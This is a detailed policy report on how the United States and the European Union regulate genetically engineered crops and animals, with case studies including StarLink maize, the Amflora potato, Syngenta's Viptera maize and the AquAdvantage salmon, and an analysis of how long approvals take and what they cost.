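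At the time, the rules covered most engineered plants. The standard method used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Scientists replaced the tumour-causing genes with useful ones. The finished plant could not cause tumours, but it still fell under the rules because *Agrobacterium* had been used to make it.

Other methods did not involve a plant pest. In 2010 the lawn-care company Scotts asked USDA whether its rules covered a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had shot the genes into the cells on metal particles and used no DNA from plant pests, so USDA replied in 2011 that the grass fell outside its rules. Bluegrass spreads easily and lives for years, so it is more likely than maize to become a weed. If Scotts had used *Agrobacterium* to make a grass with the same trait, it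 would have needed permits and a petition. In 2016 USDA gave a similar answer about a mushroom that browned more slowly because a researcher had deleted a few letters of its DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

USDA's noxious weed rules didn't close the gap. They list weeds by species or another botanical group, so USDA could use them to restrict an engineered grass only by restricting its ordinary relatives too. In 2017 the department conceded that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation".

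The same trigger also required review of plants that there was little reason to worry about. USDA reviews each new insertion of DNA separately, even when it has already cleared the same trait in the same crop. The Institute for Progress notes that a developer who combines two approved traits by engineering needs a new review, even though a breeder can combine the same traits without one by crossing two approved plants.

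One practical advantage of a trigger based on process is that a developer knows how it made a plant before anyone has studied what the plant does. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, defended genetic engineering as a trigger for roughly this reason. It expected most engineered plants to pose no significant environmental risk, but saw no scientific basis for exempting any of them before an initial review.

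### The SECURE rule and the court

USDA announced in 2004 that it would revisit its rules and took 16 years to do so. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), a 2008 proposal drew more than 88,000 comments, and USDA withdrew it in 2015. It withdrew another proposal in 2017, less than a year after publishing it. Both proposals would have made a plant's risk of becoming a noxious weed a reason for review.

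The rule that USDA finally issued in May 2020, known as SECURE, did not cover weeds. Whether a plant needed review now depended on the plant, its new trait and the trait's "mechanism of action" (the biochemical process by which the new DNA produces the trait), rather than on the method used to make it. Once USDA had cleared a combination of the three, any developer could use it again without review. The rule also exempted plants with certain small changes that conventional breeding could have produced, such as a single deletion, and developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified. For all other plants, USDA first reviewed a description of the plant, without requiring field data, to judge whether it could plausibly increase pest risk. These initial reviews took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service.

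Maize growers welcomed the rule. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now escape any oversight. The National Grain and Feed Association, whose members sell grain abroad, feared that the rule would disrupt trade because it was not transparent enough.

Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato vacated the rule. He found that USDA had ignored its own earlier reasons for reviewing weed risk. The agency had described the gap in its weed rules for more than a decade, but the new rule did not mention it. He also rejected the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could produce. USDA had justified the exemption with a 1989 study that found the risks of conventional breeding manageable, but it had not responded to the 2002 National Academy study, which called the assumption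 that all conventionally bred crops have acceptable risks "not scientifically justified".

Donato found fault with only part of the rule, but he vacated all of it, mainly because USDA had not explained how he could remove only part. He did not hold that a trigger based on the product was unscientific or illegal. He upheld the exemption for combinations that USDA had already cleared, and the decision to do without field data, because there the department had acknowledged the contrary evidence and answered it with 30 years of its own assessments. At least 99 plants had already become exempt, and he left those exemptions in place because revoking them would have caused chaos.

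### Back to the old rules

The rules from before 2020 have applied since a court vacated the 2020 regulations. USDA restarted the old procedures one at a time between January and March 2025, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, a web page by APHIS, the USDA service that runs them. Developers can again ask whether a plant meets the trigger for regulation, and they must petition USDA if it does. In August 2026, USDA deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that killed most of the species, according to *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026). USDA no longer prepares environmental analyses for these petitions, as it did under the older process, according to *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

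In 2025 USDA announced a rule, "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology", that was to take effect before the public had commented. By July 2026 it had been renamed and become an ordinary proposed rule. It would exempt plants that the EPA already regulates and products that USDA has already reviewed and released. USDA planned to publish the proposal in July but had not done so by August 3, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*. The exemption for EPA-regulated plants would remove the two USDA steps for a maize like COR121.

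USDA is also considering a much larger change. In May 2026 it asked the public whether to keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms or regulate both under its general rules on plant pests. It said that decades of reviews had revealed no materially different risks in engineered plants. The Weed Science Society of America's comment, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), opposes the move until the office that runs the general rules has a comparable scientific framework for judging risk. The commission's staff recommends that Congress tell USDA to review plausible risks and keep the closest scrutiny for novel products, such as plants that make drugs or industrial enzymes.

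### What review caught and what it missed

The Flavr Savr tomato, which went on sale in May 1994, was the first engineered whole food on the American market. Its developer, Calgene, had slowed the softening of the fruit by blocking one of its genes. Calgene asked the FDA for an opinion in 1991, and USDA released the plant in 1992. Calgene then sought formal FDA approval for a marker protein in the tomato. When some rats in a feeding study developed small stomach lesions, the FDA asked for more data and concluded that the tomato was not the cause. The review found no danger, but Calgene stopped selling the tomato within a few years because it cost too much to grow and ship.

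Pioneer's soybean with a Brazil-nut gene was a harmful product that never reached the market. Soybeans are low in methionine, a nutrient that farmers have to add to animal feed, so the company inserted a gene for a Brazil-nut protein rich in it. Some people are dangerously allergic to Brazil nuts. In *Identification of a Brazil-Nut Allergen in Transgenic Soybeans*, Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues (1996) tested blood serum from nine people with the allergy, and antibodies from eight attached to the new protein. In skin tests, three people reacted to the engineered soybean but not to the ordinary one. Pioneer had meant the soybean for animals, but it had already abandoned the project because it could not be sure of keeping the beans out of human food.

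No regulator ordered these tests or refused the soybean, and the company paid for the work itself. It had good reason to, because the FDA had told developers in 1992 to presume that a protein from an allergenic food was an allergen until they showed otherwise, and an injured customer could have sued. The tests were also unusually easy because the gene came from a food that already made people ill, so scientists knew whose blood to test.

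StarLink maize was harder to assess because people had never eaten one of its proteins, an insecticide called Cry9C that came from a soil bacterium. Cry9C withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid, as many food allergens do, so the EPA could not rule out that it was an allergen. In 1998 the agency approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for food.

The condition depended on farmers, grain elevators and mills keeping StarLink apart from other maize, though the kernels looked the same and the pollen blew into neighbouring fields. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a private laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and the developer, Aventis, gave up StarLink's registration. StarLink had covered less than half a percent of American maize land that year. Even so, Colin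 Carter and Aaron Smith's *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (2007) found that the contamination lowered maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people with apparent allergic reactions, and tests of blood samples found no antibodies to Cry9C. The EPA's outside advisers did not think the test was sensitive enough to settle the question, so harm to health has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. The EPA had correctly identified the uncertainty but relied on a condition that nobody could enforce. It has since refused to approve such crops for feed alone.

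Government controls also failed to contain engineered plants grown in field trials. In 2006, traces of an engineered rice that had not been approved for sale turned up in the American harvest, five years after its trials had ended. Importers restricted American rice. USDA then reviewed the engineered rice and released it from regulation. In 2011 its owner, Bayer, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million, so liability covered much of the damage.

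USDA's review did not cover some of the largest effects of engineered crops. Farmers who grew glyphosate-tolerant crops sprayed so much glyphosate that many weeds evolved resistance to it. In a 2013 case about glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa, a federal appeals court held that greater herbicide use and the spread of engineered genes were not plant pest harms, so USDA had to release the alfalfa from regulation regardless of those effects.

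### Two readings of the safety record

In 2016 a National Academies committee published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review of the crops' first two decades. The committee examined more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Rates of cancer, obesity and several other conditions had not diverged between North America, where people had eaten these crops since the 1990s, and Western Europe, where they mostly had not. The committee also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though it warned that long-term ecological changes are hard to trace to a cause. It did call herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

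Critics argue that this record shows the review was excessive. The Institute for Progress cites more than 4,300 safety evaluations in over 70 countries, none of which found an engineered crop less safe than a conventional one. It argues that the cost of review, about a quarter of what a company spends on a new crop, keeps out universities and small firms and leaves useful plants undeveloped. Conventional breeding faces no such review, although it also rearranges genes unpredictably. Breeders have produced a few harmful plants this way, such as the Lenape potato of the 1960s, which growers withdrew because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

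Defenders of review consider the same record a success, since the crops with no known harm are the ones that were reviewed. The Institute for Progress counts evaluations of crops that developers chose to submit. The Brazil-nut soybean isn't among the failures because Pioneer had already dropped it. The commission's staff, who want lighter rules, also say that three decades of safe cultivation demonstrate "the strength of existing regulation".

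A clean record does not by itself show whether engineered crops are almost never dangerous or whether developers and regulators stopped the dangerous ones. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. USDA has granted roughly 130 petitions. Even if 130 independent products all proved harmless, the true share of harmful ones could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. These products are also far from independent, since 99% of the land under engineered crops grows plants with herbicide tolerance, insect resistance, or both.

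The record is therefore good evidence that another herbicide-tolerant maize needs little review, but it is weak evidence about a plant with a trait that nobody has grown before. The 2016 committee similarly recommended that regulators decide how much testing any new variety needs, genetically engineered or not, based on how novel its traits are, how much harm they might do, and how many people or other organisms would be exposed to them.

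## Genetically engineered crops in the European Union

The European Union (EU) wrote new laws for genetically engineered organisms, while the United States regulated them under existing laws. A company needs approval before it can grow or sell an engineered plant in the EU, whatever the new DNA does. Scientists at an EU agency assess the risks, and politicians and officials then decide whether to approve the plant. The agency has found many engineered crops safe, but EU farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, approved in 1998.

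### From dossier to decision

Directive 2001/18 governs the release of engineered organisms into the environment, including cultivation. A company sends a dossier with an environmental risk assessment to the authorities of one member state, which can approve the plant if no other government objects. If one does, the decision moves to the EU level. Regulation 1829/2003 governs food and animal feed, and applications under it go to the EU level from the start. Companies can also use the regulation to seek approval for cultivation (Hernández San Juan, 2015, *Judgment Commentary*).

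The EU-level procedure has four steps:

1. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the dossier and publishes an opinion. It aims to do so within six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks the company for more data.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of national representatives.
3. If the committee reaches no decision, there is a second vote. Government ministers in the Council used to hold it, but since 2011 an appeal committee has done so, according to Ehnert (2014), in *From Procrastination to Procedural Perfectionism*.
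4. If the second vote is also inconclusive, the Commission decides. The old rules told it to adopt its own proposal, while the current ones say only that it may.

Deadlock is common because governments need a qualified majority either to approve a crop or to reject it. Today that means at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If governments representing 40% of the population vote in favour, 35% vote against and the rest abstain, neither side has a qualified majority. Abstaining also lets a government avoid blame for an unpopular choice, which the Commission then has to make.

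The Commission has regularly approved imports after such deadlocks, and European livestock eat large amounts of engineered soya. The Commission has been much more reluctant to approve cultivation. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed growing an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and only five supported it. The 19 did not have enough votes to reject the maize under the weighting then in force, so the Commission was free to approve it but never did.

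### The halt in approvals and the trade ruling

The EU stopped approving engineered crops in 1998, although no law required it to. Public trust in food regulators was low after the mad cow disease crisis, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing engineered products. The EU passed such rules in 2003, including a requirement to label any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9% engineered material. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with an insect-resistant sweetcorn, which could be imported but not grown in the EU.

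The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" to 24 of the 27 applications at issue. It also ruled against bans in six member states because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether engineered crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them, so the EU could keep its approval system, but it could not leave applications unanswered. The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew, because cultivation still depended on the same divided governments.

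### The Amflora potato

Ordinary potatoes contain two types of starch, and makers of paper, textiles and glue prefer one of them, amylopectin. The German chemical company BASF engineered a potato called Amflora that produced only amylopectin. BASF (2009) dates the first application to August 1996. The moratorium stopped that application, and the new laws then required new dossiers, which BASF submitted in 2003 for cultivation and in 2005 for food and feed.

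EFSA found the potato safe. Neither national representatives in December 2006 nor ministers in July 2007 reached a majority for or against cultivation. The Commission could then have approved it, but in May 2008 it asked EFSA to reassess one of the potato's genes, which makes cells resistant to certain antibiotics. Developers use such a gene as a marker, because the antibiotic kills cells that have not taken up the new DNA. Critics feared that bacteria might acquire the gene from the plants. A campaign group and the Danish government had also pointed to inconsistencies between earlier scientific opinions.

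In June 2009 EFSA again concluded that the potato was safe, with two minority opinions. The Commission approved Amflora on March 2, 2010, thirteen and a half years after the first application. The moratorium and the 32 months after the ministers' vote took up more than half of that time. EFSA's second review took only 13 of those 32 months.

BASF cited an estimate by farmers and the starch industry that Amflora could add €100 million to €200 million a year in value. On that basis, the 32-month delay cost roughly €270 million to €530 million. This is an upper limit, because the estimate comes from people who wanted the potato approved and the calculation assumes farmers would have adopted it at once.

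Approval did not secure a market for BASF's Amflora potato. Austria, Hungary and Luxembourg banned its cultivation. In a statement included in GMWatch's *Delight as GM giant leaves Europe*, the campaign group Friends of the Earth complained that an unapproved BASF variety had turned up in the first year's crop. In January 2012, BASF stopped selling Amflora and announced that it would move its plant science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reports that the unit lost about 140 jobs as a result, and that Amflora's German test sites had needed constant guards.

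A BASF board member blamed a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", so faster approval might not have saved the potato. BASF later abandoned its applications for three more potatoes, citing both regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy fields (BASF, 2013). It kept some research in Germany on soybeans that resist fungal disease.

Hungary had challenged the approval in court, arguing that the risk assessment was incomplete and breached the precautionary principle. In December 2013 the court annulled the approval on the different ground that the Commission had relied on EFSA's 2009 opinion without first showing it to the national committees. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court has annulled the Commission's decisions* (2013), this opinion expressed more uncertainty than the earlier ones, so the committees might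 have voted differently. BASF had presented the same opinion as confirmation that the potato was safe. Ehnert welcomes the court's scrutiny of the Commission but argues that the court missed a chance to address the disputes over values behind the risk assessment.

### National bans and gene editing

Several governments had long banned approved crops by claiming new evidence of risk, but EFSA usually rejected these claims. A 2015 EU directive made bans simpler by letting member states prohibit cultivation on other grounds, such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions used it within months. The EU hoped that governments with this option would stop blocking approvals for others, but the deadlocks continued.

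Gene editing raised a new question about what should trigger review. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and then selected useful plants. The 2001 directive exempts these methods. Newer tools such as CRISPR can make a small mutation at a chosen place, and many scientists expected the exemption to cover them. But in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. A plant with a single deliberate deletion therefore needed a full dossier, even though plants with hundreds of random mutations from radiation needed no review.

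The ruling was hard to enforce because laboratories cannot tell whether a small mutation came from gene editing, conventional breeding or nature if the resulting DNA is identical. A 2021 Commission study concluded that the law no longer suited some newer techniques.

### The precautionary principle

EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle but do not define it. The EU's general food law of 2002 is more precise and lets authorities take provisional measures while they seek more information if an assessment finds possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

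The precautionary principle lets a government act before anyone has proved harm, but it does not justify acting on every fear. Italy banned MON810 maize in 2013 although the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found no new evidence against it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that precaution could not justify an emergency ban on an approved food crop without evidence of a serious risk.

The best argument for precaution is that some mistakes are permanent. Engineered plants can reproduce and cross with wild relatives, and a recall cannot retrieve pollen that has already spread. If waiting does little harm and may reveal a danger, it makes sense to wait even when the danger is unlikely. Consent matters too, because neighbours and consumers share the risk while the seller and its customers get most of the benefit. People who want to avoid engineered food also need farmers to keep it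 separate, which becomes harder once a crop is widespread.

The strength of the first argument depends on the plant. Oilseed rape crosses with wild relatives in Europe, and its seeds can survive for years in the soil. Potatoes grow mostly from tubers and do not cross with Europe's wild plants, so Amflora was much less likely to spread permanently.

The main objection to the precautionary principle is that it accounts for the risks of acting but not those of waiting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that, taken literally, it forbids every option, since doing nothing is also dangerous. Fortuna, one of the potatoes BASF abandoned in 2013, resisted late blight, a disease that farmers control by spraying fungicide many times a season. Keeping Fortuna out of the fields avoided a possible harm to the environment but prolonged the known harm from spraying.

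Commission guidance from 2000 tells officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. But in the approval procedure, EFSA assesses only risk, and nobody has to estimate what farmers, consumers or the environment lose while an application is pending. The objection therefore applies more to the procedure than to the legal principle.

### The 2026 regulation

In June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants made with targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis, two "new genomic techniques". Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place. Cisgenesis inserts DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing the plant with a related species. Plants such as MON810, which contain DNA from species they cannot cross with, stay under the old rules.

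The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) puts a plant in category 1 if nature or conventional breeding could have produced it. The criteria are mostly numerical:

- A targeted edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or delete any number of them.
- A plant may have at most three such edits in any one protein-coding sequence.
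- Inserted DNA from a related species must be a continuous stretch and must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists among plants that breeders can use.
- The total number of changes may not exceed 20 per set of chromosomes. The limit is therefore 40 for maize, which has two sets, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

A plant that meets all these criteria still falls into category 2 if its developer meant it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Category 2 also includes plants with larger or more numerous changes.

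| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Does the plant meet the criteria? | Full authorisation with a risk assessment |
| Time limit | 30 working days for EFSA, then 30 for the Commission | Six months for EFSA's opinion, or four for some beneficial traits, plus extensions |
| Vote of member states | Advisory | Can end in deadlock, as before |
| National bans on cultivation under the 2015 law | No | Yes |
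| Labels | On seed | On seed and food |
| Use in organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Category 1 plants need no risk assessment before sale, and governments cannot block them by abstaining. A potato much like Amflora could qualify, because breeders can now get the same starch by disabling one gene with small deletions, without leaving a bacterial marker gene in the plant. It could complete the Category 1 check in about three months.

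The limits measure how much a plant's DNA differs from what conventional breeding can produce, rather than measuring danger directly. A small edit can still change a plant's chemistry in a harmful way. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of engineered crops, calls the scientific basis of the criteria uncertain. Supporters answer, as critics of American crop review do, that conventional breeding carries the same risk. Authorities can still use emergency powers under general food law if a category 1 plant turns out to be dangerous.

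Labelling was one of the main disputes. In 2024 the European Parliament voted for labels on products from both categories. The final law requires an "NGT-1" label on category 1 seed and an entry in a public database, but no label on the food. Farmers can avoid these plants by checking the seed label, but shoppers who want to avoid them must buy organic food or rely on voluntary labels. Organic food may still contain traces, since accidental presence does not break the organic rules.

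The Parliament had also wanted to ban patents on these plants. Small breeders often develop new varieties from their competitors' plants, and they fear that patents will force them to buy licences or risk lawsuits. The final law allows patents. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that traits and sequences that occur in nature remain unpatentable and that farmers keep the right to save seed.

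An applicant for category 1 status must disclose the relevant patents it knows about and state whether it will license any of its own on fair terms. Nobody checks these statements. The Commission must oversee a voluntary code of conduct on licensing and study how patents affect breeders and farmers. If it finds serious barriers, it must propose binding rules where appropriate.

The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but most of it will not apply until July 17, 2028, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British environment ministry. Only the articles on guidance, the patent code and the patent expert group already apply. The European Commission still has to adopt detailed rules on what applicants must submit, and it collected evidence for them in September 2026. Until July 2028, gene-edited plants need the same approval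 as other engineered crops.

### What lighter rules may change

*Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) estimates how much the choice of rules affects the time and cost of bringing a gene-edited plant to market. In its first case, which uses a survey of experts, research and development take three years and cost $6.5 million under either set of rules. Approval and launch take two more years and cost $4 million if regulators treat the plant as conventional, but eight years and $14 million if they treat it like older engineered crops.

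With future money discounted at 4% a year, the stricter rules raise the project's cost by 76%. They also delay sales, and farmers are assumed to adopt the plant more slowly, so a given annual revenue is worth 29% less at the start of the project. The annual revenue needed to break even therefore rises from about $1.4 million to $3.4 million. Across the paper's three cases, costs rise by 63 to 76% and break-even revenue rises by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8.

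Lighter rules would make viable those plants that would earn between the two break-even figures, such as varieties of minor crops. Fixed compliance costs also favour large companies. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that developing a crop under the EU's older rules often costs several tens of millions of euros, which effectively limits the market to multinationals.

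Beghin and colleagues' figures cover the cost of review to developers but not any harm that review prevents. The figures are imprecise because the experts' estimates varied widely. Experience abroad suggests that the gains may come slowly. Regnault-Roger and colleagues count more than 1,000 studies of gene-edited plants but only about ten varieties approved for commercial use, in five countries, several of which already have lighter rules.

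## How long agricultural biotechnology waits for the market

Most figures for how long an engineered crop takes to reach the market come from two surveys of large seed companies. Both surveys measured the time from the first laboratory work to the first sale, and government review is only part of that time.

The consultancy Phillips McDougall ran the first survey in 2011. *R&D trends in Crop Protection* (McDougall 2012) gives the survey's averages as 13.1 years and $136 million, including $35.1 million for regulation. Another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, repeated the survey in 2022 and found averages of 16.5 years and $115 million, including $43.2 million for regulation.

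### What the surveys measured

BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta supplied the data for the first survey. After a round of mergers, BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta supplied the data for the second, according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). CropLife International, the industry's trade federation, commissioned the first survey and distributes the second. It also commissioned AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*, a similar study of pesticides. Outsiders cannot check the companies' answers because developers treat their regulatory costs as a trade secret.

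Both surveys covered only successful traits in large commodity crops, approved for cultivation in two countries and for import into at least five. The averages therefore describe the worldwide launch of a maize or soybean trait. They exclude traits that companies abandoned, and they are a poor guide to a papaya developed for one country.

The table groups the surveys' seven stages into four. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) gives the 2011 figures for each stage, and Beghin and colleagues reproduce the 2022 figures.

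| Stage | Cost, 2011 survey | Months, 2011 survey | Cost, 2022 survey | Months, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $31.0m | 54 | $7.6m | 53 |
| Development, breeding and field testing | $69.9m | 94 | $64.2m | 143 |
| Safety studies for regulators | $17.9m | 37 | $32.9m | 112 |
| Registration, including official review | $17.2m | 49 | $10.3m | 92 |
| Sum of the stages | $136m | 234 | $115m | 400 |
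| Actual time to first sale | | 157 | | 198 |

The stages overlap, so their durations add up to far more than the actual time. AgroPages reports that regulation took 51.1% of the time in the 2022 survey, but that figure is a share of the 400 months in the bottom half of the table, where the same calendar month can count two or three times. It is commonly misread as more than eight of the 16.5 years.

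Official review takes even less time. The company runs the safety studies itself, starting about two and a half years into a project, while it is still developing the plant. Registration begins around the middle of the project and lasts 7.7 years, but that stage includes preparing dossiers for at least seven governments, and breeders are still field-testing the plant during those years. Neither survey separates how long officials had each application from how long the company spent working on it.

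Beghin and colleagues roughly estimate how much time regulation adds. They suppose that regulators treat a gene-edited plant as conventional, so field testing takes half as long and each of the two regulatory stages takes a year. The project then takes 10 years instead of 15. The five-year difference follows from their assumptions, but it is a better estimate of the delay than 16.5 years.

The same confusion affects costs. *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* (Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth) says that approval costs "soared past $100 million", citing the 2022 survey. That sum covers the whole project, and regulation accounts for 38% of it.

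Spending on regulation rose by 23% between the surveys, roughly in line with American consumer prices, but the two regulatory stages became more than twice as long. The added time matters more to most developers, because delay usually costs them more than testing. Phillips and Williams cite a study of four crops in the Philippines in which quadrupling the direct cost of compliance reduced the net benefit by 1 to 7%. A three-year delay reduced it by 34% for an insect-resistant rice and by 93% for a virus-resistant tomato.

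Phillips and Williams collected 49 estimates of regulatory costs made by economists outside the industry. The estimates range from $53,000 to $14.8 million for one trait in one country, with an average of $7.8 million. Phillips and Williams multiplied that average by seven countries to get about $55 million, which they took as broad support for the industry's figure. The support is weak because 36 of the 49 estimates come from a single study of two maize traits, which gives nearly the same range for each of nine markets. Multiplying by seven also probably counts the same laboratory tests several times, since a company can use most of them in every application.

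Official records are better evidence of delay, at least at USDA. The agency's rules give it 180 days to decide a petition to release an engineered plant from regulation. It completed 30 petitions from 2015 to 2025, none on time and only eight within 360 days, according to *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours the technology.

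### Approved at home, refused abroad

A new pesticide costs much more than an engineered trait but reaches the market sooner. Seed Today (2026) reports an average cost of $307 million and an average time of 11.4 years from AgbioInvestor's latest pesticide study. Trade is one likely reason for the shorter wait. A company can launch a pesticide country by country, but a new trait has to wait for approval in the main importing countries because grain from thousands of farms is mixed before export.

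China makes this wait longer by refusing to accept an application until the exporting country has approved the crop. *Getting an Imported GM Crop Approved in China* (Jin, Drabik and colleagues, 2019) examined the 50 engineered varieties that China approved for import from 2002 to 2017. The average review took 34 months, and reviews became considerably longer after 2010. On average, China approved a variety 4.2 years after the United States did, although the Chinese review tended to be shorter than the American or European one. Much of the lag comes from having to apply to one country after another.

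Syngenta sold its Viptera maize in the United States without waiting for China to approve it. The maize contains a trait called MIR162 that protects the plant from caterpillars. The United States approved it for cultivation in 2010, and farmers began planting it in 2011. Syngenta (2014) says the company applied for approval in China in March 2010.

China was a minor customer then, but its purchases of American maize rose from about 1 million tonnes in the 2010–11 trade year to 5.2 million in the next, according to Tidgren's *Pending Syngenta Lawsuits Raise Numerous Questions*. China's official policy was to tolerate no trace of an unapproved trait, and it began enforcing this against Viptera in November 2013 by turning away American shipments. Viptera made up only 3% of the American crop, according to Iowa State University's *Syngenta Litigation Still Pending Despite China's Viptera Approval*,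 but traces of it were enough to get a whole cargo rejected. China approved the trait in December 2014, 57 months after Syngenta says it applied. Jin and colleagues put the wait at 71 months, the longest in their sample, which would mean that Syngenta applied before the United States had approved the trait.

Grain exporters and farmers who had never planted Viptera sued Syngenta. A grain trade association estimated the industry's losses at up to $2.9 billion, according to Agri-Pulse's *China approves Syngenta's corn seed trait after months of resistance*. Syngenta's share of the blame was hard to establish because several record harvests had also lowered maize prices. The company argued that nobody had ever held a firm liable for selling an American-approved product in America merely because a foreign government had not yet approved it. The farmers replied that Syngenta knew about the export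 market and had ignored the industry's standards for launching new traits.

In June 2017 a jury ordered Syngenta to pay Kansas farmers $217.7 million. The company agreed that September to settle the claims of farmers, grain handlers and ethanol producers nationwide for $1.51 billion, and a judge gave final approval in December 2018. The order, *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2018), gave a third of the money to the lawyers. About 340,000 claimants shared the remaining $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each before other expenses. Some large exporters sued separately, and one, ADM, reached a confidential settlement, according to Business Recorder's *ADM, Syngenta settle lawsuit over biotech corn exports to China*.

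The judge said the case had raised "very close questions of fact", and because it was settled, no appeal court decided whether Syngenta had a duty to wait. But the risk of such a large liability can delay a launch even if the law doesn't require a company to wait. Dow held back the full launch of its Enlist maize, which USDA had released in 2014, until China approved imports in 2017. American liability law in effect gave China's regulators some control over what American farmers could plant.

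### The AquAdvantage salmon

Engineered animals have waited longer than crops. The best-known case is the AquAdvantage salmon, which reaches market size in 16 to 18 months, about half the usual time. It carries a growth-hormone gene from the chinook salmon and DNA from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish, to keep that gene switched on. The FDA reviewed the salmon as a new animal drug, on the theory that the inserted DNA is a substance meant to change how the animal's body works.

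The dates up to 2016 come mostly from BioBeef Blog's *Fishy Business* (2016), by the animal geneticist Alison Van Eenennaam, who supports the technology.

| Period | What happened | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1995 | Scientists in Canada create the first fish and breed a stable line | Science |
| 1995–2009 | The company opens a file with the FDA, submits its first study in 2001 and its last in 2009 | Producing data, without written FDA guidance for engineered animals until 2009 |
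| 2009–2015 | The FDA consults outside advisers in 2010, publishes a draft environmental assessment in 2012 and approves the salmon in November 2015 | The agency, and probably politics |
| 2016–2019 | Congress blocks imports until the FDA settles how to label the fish | Politics |
| 2019–2021 | The company raises its first American fish in Indiana | Biology |
| 2021–2024 | American sales begin, and the company runs out of money | Market |

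Of the 20 years between the first file and approval, 14 passed before the FDA had all the required studies. That doesn't cleanly separate the company's time from the agency's, since the FDA reviewed studies as they arrived and the company could not be sure what it would have to prove. The six years after the last study are harder to excuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Salmon* records claims that political interference caused the delay, and members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills to restrict or label the fish.

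The developer, AquaBounty, had spent more than $60 million by the time its salmon was approved. The approval covered one hatchery in Canada and one farm in Panama, with a combined output of about 100 tonnes a year, while the United States consumed 700,000 tonnes of salmon. Congress then stopped the fish from entering the country. In December 2016 the FDA billed AquaBounty $113,000, the annual fee for an approved animal drug, while the agency's import ban kept the fish off the market.

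The conditions addressed the main risk, that fast-growing fish might escape and compete or breed with wild salmon. AquaBounty produced only sterile females and kept them in tanks on land. Environmental and fishing groups sued in 2016, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the fish escaped anyway. He ordered a new analysis but left the approval in force, so the lawsuit did not keep the fish off the market.

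In December 2024, AquaBounty (2024) announced that it would close its last working farm and cull the remaining fish because it could not raise enough cash. Mongabay's *Campaigners celebrate as firm making first-ever GMO fish ceases operations* (2024) gives two explanations. Van Eenennaam said that fierce opposition from activists would deter any company from investing in genetically modified animals. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth said that people did not want to eat them. Several large grocery chains had promised campaigners not to stock the fish. But other companies that raise ordinary salmon in tanks on land have lost heavily too, so AquaBounty might have failed even with an earlier approval and shops willing to sell its fish.

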